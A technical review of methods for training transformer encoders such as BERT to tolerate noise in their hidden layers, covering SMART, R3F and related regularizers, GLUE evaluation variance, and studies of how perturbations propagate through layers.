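# Training transformer encoders to resist noise in their hidden layers

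## Hidden states, perturbations and how robustness is measured

An encoder is a transformer, a type of neural network, that reads a whole text at once and outputs one vector (a list of numbers) for each piece of it. Software uses these vectors to classify documents, retrieve passages or judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018. RoBERTa, a close variant, followed in 2019. Before it produces its final output, an encoder computes many intermediate vectors, called hidden states. From 2019 to 2023, several research groups trained encoders so that a small change to the hidden states would barely alter the output. Most of them wanted better accuracy on ordinary tasks, and some also hoped for models that are harder to fool.

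Text-generating models have since drawn most of the attention, but encoders remain in use. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, an encoder with a newer architecture and more training data. Its developers still tested it on the benchmark that most of the noise-training papers used.

### From text to hidden states

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the design that nearly all the later work builds on. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It puts a classification token at the front and, if the input is a pair of sentences, a separator token between them. The embedding layer then turns each token into a vector by adding three learned vectors, one each for the token, its position and the sentence it belongs to. The sum has 768 numbers in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large.

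At this point the word "bank" has the same token vector in a text about rivers as in a text about loans. The stacked layers, 12 in the base model and 24 in the large one, bring in the context. Each has the two parts that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gave its encoder. Self-attention mixes information between tokens: each token's new vector is a weighted average over transformed vectors of all the tokens, and the weights depend on the text. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Around each part runs a residual connection, which adds the part's input to its output, and layer normalisation then rescales the sum. With $X$ for the hidden states of all tokens, the attention half reads, in the notation of *A Practical Survey on Faster and Lighter Transformers* (2021),

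$$X_A = \text{LayerNorm}(\text{Attention}(X) + X),$$

and the feed-forward half has the same form, with $X_A$ in place of $X$. Because of the "$+X$", whatever enters a layer, noise included, has a direct route past the attention step.

To classify a text, BERT takes the last hidden state of the classification token and multiplies it by a small matrix with one row per label. A softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. This matrix is called the classification head. For two labels in BERT-large, it has 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights.

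Training has two stages. In pre-training, BERT learns from about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia by predicting the tokens at a random 15% of positions, most of them masked, and whether one sentence followed another in the source text. Fine-tuning starts from those weights, adds a randomly initialised head and trains all the weights on labelled examples of one task. Some tasks have only a few thousand examples, so a model with 340 million weights can easily fit chance patterns in the training set. This risk motivates almost every noise-training method.

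### What counts as a perturbation

An encoder with $n$ layers is a chain of functions. Layer $i$ takes the hidden state $h^i$ and computes $h^{i+1} = g_i(h^i)$, where $h^1$ comes from the embedding layer. Perturbing the model means replacing some $h^i$ with $h^i + \delta$ and running the remaining layers as usual. Four choices define the perturbation, and papers that all use the term "noise" often differ on all four.

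Perturbations differ in where they are injected and how large they are. The change can go into the embeddings, a single higher layer, or every layer at once. To specify size, some authors limit each coordinate of the perturbation $\delta$, while others give the standard deviation $\sigma$ of random noise in each coordinate. For a state with 1,024 coordinates, Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ has a total length of about $32\sigma$, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

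Perturbations also differ in how their direction is chosen. A random perturbation comes from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the model. A worst-case perturbation comes from using gradient steps to search for the $\delta$ of limited size with the largest effect. For very small changes, the output moves by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives. If the output is one number and the state has 1,024 coordinates, the worst $\delta$ points along the gradient. A random $\delta$ of the same length is spread over 1,024 directions, so it typically moves the output only $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or one thirty-second, as far. A model can therefore be robust to random noise and still be fragile in a few directions that random noise almost never hits.

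The last choice is whether to add noise only in training or also in testing. *HyPe* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) adds it only in training, which is common. Test accuracy then shows how well the noisy training prepared the model for clean inputs. Many papers never separately measure whether the trained model tolerates noise in its hidden states.

### Three training recipes

Let $h$ be the hidden state at the injection layer, $p(h)$ the label probabilities that the rest of the network computes from it, and $y$ the correct label. Plain fine-tuning minimises the ordinary loss $\ell(p(h), y)$, which is small when $p(h)$ puts high probability on $y$.

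The simplest change is to train on noisy states:

$$\ell(p(h+\delta),\, y), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Yuan and colleagues add fresh noise to the input of every layer. They train the model to predict the right label despite the noise, without adding a term to the loss. They also switch off dropout, the standard practice of setting randomly chosen hidden values to zero during training, because they found that the method works better without it.

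A consistency penalty keeps the clean loss and adds a charge for any difference $D$ between the clean and the noisy result:

$$\ell(p(h), y) + \lambda\, D\big(p(h),\, p(h+\delta)\big), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

$\lambda$ sets the weight of consistency relative to accuracy. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) presents R3F, which has this form and adds noise to the embeddings. *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares hidden states instead of output probabilities and uses squared distance for $D$. *Multi-Layer Random Perturbation Training for improving Model Generalization Efficiently* (Kanashiro Pereira, Taya and Kobayashi, 2021) presents RAPT, which combines a penalty of this kind with noise in hidden layers.

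The strictest recipe charges for the worst change inside a small ball of radius $\epsilon$:

$$\ell(p(h), y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D\big(p(h),\, p(h+\delta)\big).$$

This is the smoothness penalty that *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) applies to the embeddings. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a network of this size, so gradient steps approximate it.

Neither penalty depends on the label $y$, so giving a wrong answer consistently, with and without noise, adds no extra loss. Training on noisy states does penalize such answers, but it doesn't directly penalize differences between the clean and noisy outputs.

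The recipes also differ in how much computation they need. An ordinary training step takes one forward pass and one backward pass to compute gradients, and adding noise to the hidden states requires almost no extra computation. According to Aghajanyan and colleagues, R3F needs a second forward pass, while SMART needs an additional forward and backward pass for every gradient step in its search.

### KL divergence

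For classification, the usual $D$ comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

It is zero when the two agree. Say a model gives the labels "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean state, and 0.7 and 0.3 on the noisy one. With natural logarithms,

$$0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.226 - 0.110 = 0.116.$$

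Swapping the distributions gives 0.154, so the order matters. SMART and R3F remove this dependence by adding the two directions, which gives 0.270 here.

If the noise moves "yes" from 0.6 to 0.4, the shift is again 0.2, but the predicted label flips. The symmetrised divergence is only 0.162. KL is highly sensitive to changes near certainty and does not account for the decision boundary, so a falling penalty during training does not by itself mean that fewer answers change. For tasks where the output is a single score, Jiang and colleagues use the squared difference instead.

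### The tasks, and the trouble with RTE

Nearly all papers on these methods report results on *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine English language-understanding tasks built from existing datasets. Five of the tasks recur across these papers.

| Task | What the model must decide | Training examples | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does the first sentence entail the second? | 2,490 | Accuracy |
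| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,668 | Accuracy and F1 |
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical English? | 8,551 | Matthews correlation |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 5,749 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| MNLI | Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither? | about 393,000 | Accuracy |

The first four training sizes come from *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025); many papers repeat the GLUE paper's figure of 7,000 for STS-B. F1 combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that it finds. Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing. Pearson correlation compares the model's scores with human scores by value, and Spearman correlation compares them by rank. Papers usually multiply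 all of these measures by 100 and report them in points.

GLUE's organisers keep several sets of test labels private, so researchers mostly report scores on the development sets. The development set for RTE has only 277 examples, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.36 points. If a model's true accuracy were 70%, the random choice of examples alone would put its score more than about 2.8 points away from that on a third of samples this size.

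Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this error, though not enough. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the smallest improvement that an experiment would detect four times out of five. For RTE's test set of 3,000 examples, it was 1.23 points over the best model of the time. Because error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, the smallest detectable improvement with 277 examples would be about 4 points.

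Results also depend on the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of a run, such as the head's initial weights and the order of the training examples. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large on RTE 625 times, changing only the seeds. The standard deviation of the scores was about 7 points, partly because some runs failed and did little better than always choosing the more common label, which scores 53%. Their best run reached 77.3%, about 7 points above published results for the same model, a gain that could have been mistaken for a major improvement in method.

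More stable training reduces the variation between random seeds but does not eliminate it. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) cut the standard deviation on RTE from 4.5 to 2.7 points over 25 seeds, mainly by training for longer and correcting a detail of the optimiser. Hua and colleagues reported 1.8 points with plain fine-tuning, and Zhou and colleagues reported 0.5 points for RoBERTa-large, over only five seeds.

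If the standard deviation across seeds is 2 points, a middling value, and two methods each get three seeds, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 1.6 points. A 2-point gain is then hardly any evidence that one method is better. With 25 seeds each, the standard error falls to 0.6 points, and the same gain is easy to distinguish from seed noise. Even then, all 50 runs are scored on the same 277 questions, so using many seeds can establish whether a method helps on this development set, but not whether it helps on RTE-like questions in general.

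### Four things called robustness

The literature uses "robust" and "stable" for at least four properties, and a paper can show one while its introduction promises another.

Stability to hidden noise is a property of a single trained model. Measuring it means adding $\delta$ to a hidden state and checking how far the later states or the output move. This requires no labels and no second training run.

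Stability across random seeds concerns the training procedure. Mosbach and colleagues define it through the variance of accuracy over runs,

$$\text{Var}_A\big[\text{Accuracy}(f_A)\big],$$

where $f_A$ is the classifier that one run of the randomised procedure $A$ produces. They also give a per-point version, which takes the variance for each example first and averages afterwards. The two can come apart. In the RTE experiments of Zhou and colleagues, accuracy varied by only half a point between seeds, yet two runs gave different answers to about 7% of the questions, or 20 of the 277. Errors had moved from one question to another while their number stayed nearly the same.

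Most people outside the field would expect a "robust" model to answer correctly even when someone introduces typos, swaps in synonyms or rephrases a sentence. AdvGLUE tests this using GLUE tasks with texts altered to make models fail. These edits are much larger than the perturbations in the formulas above. A synonym replaces a token's whole vector, whereas SMART lets each coordinate of an embedding move by no more than 0.00001. Tolerance of such tiny changes may help with larger ones, but we need experiments to find out whether it does.

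Robustness can also be measured as accuracy on datasets whose texts come from other sources, without any perturbation. MNLI includes this test, with a "matched" section that draws on the same sources as the training data and a "mismatched" section that draws on different ones. A stricter variant freezes a model after fine-tuning on one task and trains only a new head for another, to see how much general information the model's hidden states still hold.

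### Why anyone wants stability to hidden noise

Users never see hidden states, and nobody adds noise to them in normal operation. The argument for making them resistant to noise is therefore that it should have other benefits.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a very flexible model can overfit by bending its decision boundary around individual training examples, and that it has less room to do so if its output must stay nearly constant in a neighbourhood of each example. Hua and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work observing that in networks which generalise well, noise injected at lower layers has little effect on higher ones. They found BERT's upper layers sensitive to such noise and took this as a reason to reduce that sensitivity through training. The correlation does not establish that reducing sensitivity to noise will make a model generalise, so their accuracy experiments are stronger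 evidence for the method than this argument.

Aghajanyan and colleagues aim to prevent representational collapse, in which fine-tuning on one narrow task erodes the general information that the hidden states gained from pre-training. Their penalty is meant to discourage unnecessary change. Yuan and colleagues start from evidence that different layers encode different kinds of linguistic information, and conclude that noise should be added to all of them, not just the embeddings.

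Hidden states are also easier to perturb than text. Text is discrete, so there is no gradient to follow in choosing which word to change, while hidden states are continuous. Perturbing millions of them takes little compute, and nobody has to check that an altered sentence still means the same thing.

However, a stable model can still be useless. A failed RTE run that gives every sentence pair the same label is perfectly stable under noise, but it scores 53%. A consistency penalty pushes a model toward this behavior when $\lambda$ is too high.

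## How noise injected into one layer travels through the model

Hua and colleagues measured what happens to noise inside BERT, since there would be little reason to train against noise in the hidden states if it faded on its own. The measurements were groundwork for a training method that penalises drift at every layer above the one where the noise is injected.

### The measurement in BERT and RoBERTa

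In an experiment with BERT-large on the paraphrase task MRPC, researchers added Gaussian noise to one layer's output, scaled to 5% of that output's norm. They measured the distance between the clean and noisy hidden states at each later layer, then repeated this with noise added at other layers. The noise shrank quickly in the lower layers but became volatile in the higher ones. Among the several models compared, the more accurate ones usually had less noise near the top.

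The result appears only as curves, without exact values. The curves show absolute distance, which can rise or fall simply because the norms of the hidden states do.

Hua, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization*, fixed the second problem by dividing the distance by the length of the clean state. They used RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on MRPC, again with 5% noise. The relative distance again shrank rapidly in the lower layers, then became volatile, most visibly around layers 14 to 20 of 24. In a second plot, they injected noise at layer 1 of several fine-tuned models. The more stable models tended to be more accurate, especially when stability was measured at the higher layers. Hua and colleagues call this correlation "obviously positive" in one place and "roughly positive" in another, and give no coefficient.

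For contrast, the paper reprints an older plot for VGG-19, an image-recognition network trained on small photographs, in which 10% noise faded rapidly as it moved up through the layers. The paper concludes that convolutional image networks are much more resilient than transformers, but one example of each is weak evidence for such a general claim. VGG-19 also has no residual connections, and the calculation below shows that this alone could account for much of the difference.

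### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

These models differed in accuracy and in their response to noise after fine-tuning. Nobody controlled their stability, so anything that made a run go well could have improved both accuracy and stability.

Accuracy could also cause stability. A model that has learned MRPC well might gather its upper hidden states into two tight clusters, one for paraphrases and one for non-paraphrases. Noise that leaves a state inside its cluster would then fade. In that case, stability would be a result of learning the task, and forcing it on a model that hadn't learned the task would not help.

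The accuracy differences are also small. With plain fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large, the standard deviation across seeds on MRPC was 0.9 points, or about four of the 408 validation examples. When a few models differ by amounts that small, their ranking is partly due to chance.

Sensitivity in the upper layers is not a defect in itself, because a classifier has to respond strongly to some small differences. Changing one word, for example, can turn a paraphrase into a contradiction. Tests with random noise don't show whether a layer is sensitive only to the differences that matter or to all of them.

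### How a layer damps or amplifies noise

A rough calculation shows why noise can grow or shrink as it passes through a layer. It is far simpler than the theory of noise stability that Haris and colleagues later developed. Take one token's hidden state $x$ with noise $\delta$, and let $f$ be the attention or feed-forward part of the layer. The residual connection turns $x$ into $x + f(x)$. For small noise, it turns $\delta$ into $\delta + J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $f$, and this can be larger or smaller than $\delta$.

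Two ratios matter. Let $b = \|f(x)\| / \|x\|$ be the size of the part's output relative to the state, and $a = \|J\delta\| / \|\delta\|$ the size of its response to the noise relative to the noise. Unrelated directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so lengths add as in Pythagoras' theorem. The noise, measured as a share of the state's length, then changes by the factor

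$$\sqrt{\frac{1+a^2}{1+b^2}}.$$

If the part responds more strongly to the state than to the noise, the noise shrinks relative to the state. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.6$ the factor is 0.895, so 5% noise becomes 4.5%. Each layer has two such parts, so over 12 layers the noise falls to 0.35%. With the two values swapped, it would grow to 71% over the same 12 layers, though the small-noise approximation no longer holds at that level. Modest differences between layers are enough to produce both halves of the curves that Hua and colleagues plotted.

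Without the residual connection, the factor would be $a/b$, which is 0.5 in the first case. The residual connection therefore slows both damping and amplification, so a network without one, such as VGG-19, can damp noise much faster.

The right-angle assumption can fail. A part that has learned to correct errors may write a vector pointing against the noise. With $a = 0.3$, that would cut the noise to 70% of its length in one step, ignoring any change in the length of the state. A vector pointing in the same direction as the noise would increase it to 130%.

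Layer normalisation removes little of the injected noise. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The division scales the noise and the hidden state equally, so their ratio doesn't change. Layer normalisation fully removes only noise that shifts all coordinates equally or stretches the vector, which covers two directions out of 1,024. The gains can reduce or amplify the remaining noise, depending on whether it lies in coordinates with small or large gains.

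Attention can reduce noise by averaging across tokens. If every token carries independent noise and a token attends equally to 16 others, averaging cuts the noise to a quarter and preserves whatever the 16 vectors have in common. This makes $a$ small relative to $b$. A token that attends to only one other token gets no such reduction.

However, noise also changes the attention weights. Suppose a token splits its attention evenly between two others. If noise shifts the gap between their scores by 1, the split goes from 50/50 to 73/27, and the output changes a lot if the two tokens carry very different vectors. If the gap had started at 5, narrowing it by 1 would only have lowered the larger weight from 99.3% to 98.2%. Attention therefore amplifies noise most when its weights are evenly split between tokens with very different vectors. Hua and colleagues did not measure these effects separately,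 so we don't know which of them made layers 14 to 20 volatile.

### Removing whole layers

A 5% nudge is far smaller than the changes Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) made to text-generating models in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. Without retraining, they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 models (12 to 48 layers) and four Pythia models (24 or 32 layers). They compared predictions on text from the Pile, a large collection of training text. In their summary, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy.

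By the calculation above, deleting one part with $b = 0.3$ changes the state by about 29% of its length, and deleting a layer removes two parts. Deleting a middle layer did little harm, and swapping two middle layers did even less, but removing or moving the first layer ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections are part of the reason a model can tolerate losing a layer. The state passes straight to the next layer, and later layers may be able to do some of the deleted layer's computation. That would also explain how the same model can still amplify random noise. Deleting a layer leaves a state that the model might have produced slightly earlier, whereas Gaussian noise pushes the state in directions that may never occur in normal use.

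Lad and colleagues also found GPT-2 more robust than Pythia and offered two possible reasons. GPT-2 has fewer parameters per layer, so deleting a layer removes less. It was also trained with dropout, which may have encouraged redundancy. Dropout is a form of noise in the hidden states, so if the second explanation is right, training with other kinds of noise might also make a model more robust. They did not test that explanation.

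### Noise in the weights of DistilBERT

In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) study a model closer to the encoders in this report. One of their experiments uses DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with six layers and about 65 million parameters, fine-tuned to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They perturbed its weights, which changed the hidden states indirectly.

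The researchers picked six places in the model, from the position vectors in the embedding layer to the final classifier, and damaged one at a time. They removed the smallest weights, replaced weights with their signs, added Gaussian noise, flipped signs or shuffled the values. After each change they measured F1 on the test set. The earliest places were the least robust. Replacing their weights with signs brought predictions close to random as more weights were removed, whereas the deepest places kept high F1 under the same treatment. The overall trend was the same with Gaussian noise. The F1 values appear only in plots.

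This result is compatible with the BERT measurement, in which noise from lower layers faded. Damaged weights affect every token, and they affect similar tokens in similar ways, whereas attention can average out only errors that are independent between tokens. The comparison between layers is also uneven, because removing 40% of the position vectors is not the same size of change as removing 40% of a feed-forward matrix.

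Jankowski and colleagues looked for damping directly by comparing clean and damaged hidden activity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of vectors have the same geometry. Similarity stayed high throughout the model when they removed up to 40% of the position weights. When they removed more, the first feed-forward step in the first layer stayed closer to its clean activity than the damaged position layer did. So at least one early step damped the disturbance, even though damage at this depth hurt the final score most.

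### Altered text is a different kind of disturbance

A typo also changes hidden states, but injected noise imitates that change poorly. Suppose a typo replaces one token in a 20-token sentence. If the new token's vector is as long as the old one and unrelated to it, the change at that position is 141% of the vector's length, and the other 19 positions don't change at first. The root-mean-square change over the sentence is 32%, compared with 5% in the experiments of Hua and colleagues. Attention then spreads the change to the other tokens. Unlike Gaussian noise, the change also has a meaning, and sometimes it changes the right answer.

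This last problem affects *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned or obtained versions of BERT-base, GPT-2 and T5-base for the GLUE tasks and altered the test texts in eight ways, such as dropping verbs, swapping words or changing characters with a probability of 10%. They measured robustness by dividing a model's score on altered text by its score on clean text, using accuracy or the task's usual metric, so 1 means no loss.

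| Change to the text | BERT on CoLA | BERT on MRPC | BERT on STS-B | GPT-2 on MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs dropped | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Characters changed | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Irrelevant words added | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gender of words switched | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The character changes are better evidence of fragility than the result of 0.05 for dropped verbs on CoLA, at least on MRPC and STS-B. CoLA tests whether a sentence is grammatical, and a sentence without its verb usually isn't, so a model that correctly labels it ungrammatical is marked down.

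Neerudu and colleagues rank GPT-2 as the most robust of the three models, but their ratio overstates the robustness of weak models, which have little accuracy above chance to lose. GPT-2 got only 56.7% of clean RTE questions right, little better than guessing, and its robustness scores on RTE lie between 0.97 and 1.02.

They report that the affected layers vary somewhat with model and task, but that certain layers are consistently affected across models. They also compared each model before and after fine-tuning and found that the last layers had changed more than the first. RoBERTa's volatile region is also in the upper half, so fine-tuning may create some of the volatility there, although the 2021 paper describes the upper layers of pre-trained BERT as already sensitive.

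### Typos and token changes inside GPT-2 and Qwen2.5

In *How Perturbations Propagate* (September 2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues followed six kinds of change to 300 Wikipedia passages through four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, all of which generate text. They measured the effect on the output by the number of edits needed to turn the text generated from the clean passage into the text generated from the altered one, scaled from 0 to 1.

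In the smallest GPT-2, changing 5% of characters at random gave a score of 0.54, and keyboard typos gave 0.51. Replacing 5% of tokens gave only 0.18. These rates are not comparable, because changing 5% of characters alters far more than 5% of words, and the tokenizer often splits a misspelt word into several unfamiliar tokens.

Across GPT-2's 12 layers, similarity to the clean hidden states, measured with CKA, generally fell as the changes to the text became heavier. It was lowest for character changes and typos and stayed comparatively high when Chan and colleagues only shuffled tokens within a stretch of text. But CKA compares the clean and altered texts position by position, so when a typo splits one token into three, every later token is misaligned. This misalignment accounts for part of the measured difference. Token replacement and shuffling keep the number of tokens fixed, so their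 layer-by-layer results are easier to trust.

For each passage, Chan and colleagues used gradients to find replacement tokens that hurt the model's predictions most, then put random tokens in the same positions for comparison. They measured the average negative log-probability of the tokens, which is higher when the model predicts worse. GPT-2 scored 3.92 on unaltered text.

| Model | 5% of tokens, random | 5%, chosen by gradient | 30%, random | 30%, chosen by gradient |
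|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 4.81 | 5.38 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 4.89 | 8.29 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 8.61 | 9.80 |

Chosen tokens did more damage than random ones in all six models, and in the smallest GPT-2 they also left the hidden states less similar to the clean ones. So worst-case perturbations do more damage than random ones with real tokens as well as with small vectors.

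Chan and colleagues also restored the clean outputs of individual attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer), one at a time, while the rest of the model processed altered text. Restoring heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to recovered more of the lost prediction quality. With token replacement, the rank correlation between copying and recovery across GPT-2's 144 heads was 0.73 after controlling for layer and each head's overall strength. This correlation fits the idea that such heads carry a wrong token's identity onward, but doesn't prove it.

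### The layers that change most are not the ones to repair

If a model fails on a misspelt question, it seems natural to blame the layer where the hidden states differ most and to fix that one. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, tested this in August 2026 on five text-generating models with up to 9 billion parameters. They altered school-level maths problems with typos, scanning errors, homophones and similar changes, and made three measurements at each depth:

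- how far the average hidden state moved, measured by the angle between clean and altered versions;
- how many failed answers became correct when they put the clean hidden state back at that layer;
- how much accuracy on altered problems changed when they trained a small add-on (an adapter) in a window of about five layers there.

The first measurement split the models into two groups. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the text change caused a large early shift, and later layers removed 21% to 60% of it. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the shift started small and grew with depth, though homophones were a partial exception. The growth was steeper in larger Qwen models, with the ratio of late to early shift rising from 1.6 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.1 at 14 billion. In BERT and RoBERTa, the lower layers damp the noise and the layers above them are volatile, but this pattern evidently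 does not hold for all transformers.

Restoring clean states gave results reliable enough to interpret in only two of the five models, Phi-3.5 and Llama-3. In both, it helped most in the early layers and least where the states had moved most, with rank correlations of −0.88 and −0.72 between how much restoring helped and how far the states had moved. Neighbouring layers are so similar that Labiosa and colleagues estimate there are effectively only three to five independent layers, so the direction of the correlations is more believable than their exact values.

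Adapters gave a third answer.

| Model | Restoring clean states helped most | Worst adapter window | Best adapter window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | Layers 1–8 | Layers 10–14: −5.3 points | Layers 27–31: +0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Layer 1, with benefit through layer 8 | Layers 5–9: −6.4 points | Layers 27–31: +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unreliable | Layers 8–11: −7.8 points | Layers 24–27: +0.3 |

Even the best windows barely helped, and using adapters in all layers at once lowered performance by 8.6 to 13.6 points. Labiosa and colleagues explain that an adapter applies a learned correction to every input, including clean ones, and disturbs all the layers above it, whereas restoring a clean state is a perfect correction made only where needed. They confirmed that early adapters changed the later hidden states on clean problems more than deep adapters did.

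They also describe the layers flagged by their diagnostics as the most damaging places for an adapter, but their results support this only loosely. In Phi-3.5, the worst window lies above the layers where restoration worked best. For Llama-3, the first round skipped layers 10–14. When they retrained the adapters and included that window, it lost 12.2 points, again the worst result. In both models, adapters did the most damage in the middle layers, which the restoration test had not identified.

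The size of the hidden shift also did not predict which model would handle typos better. On three further kinds of typo, Llama-3's final hidden states moved about five times as far as Phi-3.5's, but Llama-3 kept 87% to 90% of the answers it had originally got right, compared with 60% to 72% for Phi-3.5. Penalising the size of the shift would therefore have favoured Phi-3.5, even though it lost more answers.

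All five are text generators, and the restoration test would have to change for an encoder. An encoder processes the text once, so replacing all the hidden states at any one layer with clean ones also cleans everything above it and gives exactly the original output. Every layer would therefore get a perfect score. A generator reuses the states of its earlier layers for each new token, so restoring an early layer cleans more of what it will later use, which may be part of why early layers did so well. In an encoder, the test would have to restore single tokens or attention heads to tell one layer from another.

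## SMART: penalising the worst small change to the input embeddings

SMART, the method of Jiang and colleagues, perturbs only the output of the embedding layer and doesn't measure how much the states of the intermediate layers change. Most of the later methods modify SMART.

SMART stands for "smoothness-inducing adversarial regularization" and "Bregman proximal point optimization". The smoothness penalty uses the worst-case method introduced earlier. The proximal term discourages abrupt changes in the model's predictions during training.

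### Where the penalty comes from

The smoothness penalty began in image recognition. Earlier researchers had trained networks on inputs altered to make the correct label less likely. This method, called adversarial training, needs the correct label for every input. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) replaced that label with the model's own current prediction and looked for the small change to the input that moves the prediction furthest. The prediction serves as a "virtual" label, so the method also works on unlabelled data.

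*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) compared this penalty with a version that uses random directions. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the test error was 1.11% with neither, 0.84% with random directions and 0.64% with worst-case ones. When only 100 of the training digits had labels, the error was 6.81% with random directions and 1.36% with worst-case ones. The first comparison, where the gap is smaller, is more relevant to SMART, which uses only labelled examples.

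Jiang and colleagues say they were the first to apply such a penalty to fine-tuning pre-trained language models. The idea later spread to pre-training. Microsoft's *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding (MT-DNN)* presents ALUM, an algorithm for adversarial pre-training. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists virtual adversarial training among the ways to make language models robust, and notes that such penalties usually take less compute than adversarial training but can be weaker against targeted attacks.

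### The objective

Let $x_i$ be the embeddings of all the tokens in text $i$, $y_i$ its label, and $f(x_i;\theta)$ the label probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ computes. Leaving the proximal term aside, SMART's exact version of the worst-case objective is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell_s\big(f(\tilde x_i;\theta),f(x_i;\theta)\big).$$

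For classification, $\ell_s$ is the symmetrised KL divergence. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, so the ball is a cube, and every coordinate of every token's embedding can move by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others.

Miyato and colleagues instead limited the Euclidean norm of the perturbation. With text, a fixed norm would be spread over more coordinates in a long sentence than in a short one. Jiang and colleagues chose to limit each coordinate because that limit stays the same for any sentence length and needs less tuning.

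### One training step

The settings below are the ones in the paper.

1. Draw a batch of texts and compute their embeddings and predictions.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ to every coordinate of the embeddings.
3. Run the model on the noisy embeddings, compute the divergence from the clean predictions, and backpropagate it to the embeddings. The resulting gradient gives the direction in which the divergence grows fastest.
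4. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry, multiply it by the step size $\eta=10^{-3}$ and add it to the noisy embeddings.
5. Project the result back into the cube, which means clipping every coordinate that has moved more than $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ from its clean value.
6. Run the model on these perturbed embeddings to get the penalty, add it to the task loss and the proximal term, and update the weights once.

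The random start in step 2 is necessary. With no perturbation, the divergence is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and gives no direction to follow.

### A step a hundred times longer than the radius

The gradient step can move a coordinate by up to $10^{-3}$, but the cube allows only $10^{-5}$. Most coordinates therefore overshoot, and the projection puts them on the cube's edge.

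A text of 128 tokens with 768 dimensions each has 98,304 coordinates. If their gradients followed a normal distribution, the largest would be about 4.4 standard deviations from zero, and about 96% of the coordinates would end on the edge. Real gradients may be more uneven. If a typical gradient were a hundredth of the largest, the share would fall to about half.

For a coordinate on the edge, only the sign of the gradient has mattered, and the perturbation is close to $\epsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$, where $g$ is the gradient. With every coordinate on the edge, its Euclidean length is

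$$\sqrt{128\times 768}\times 10^{-5}\approx 0.003.$$

SMART's perturbation is tiny. Kanashiro Pereira and colleagues, who developed RAPT, looked up the ten words whose vectors lay closest to "country" in a model trained with SMART. After the perturbation, the same ten words were closest, in the same order, and no similarity score had changed by more than 0.0004. In 16-bit arithmetic, rounding could erase the perturbation entirely, because representable numbers near 0.5 are about 0.0005 apart.

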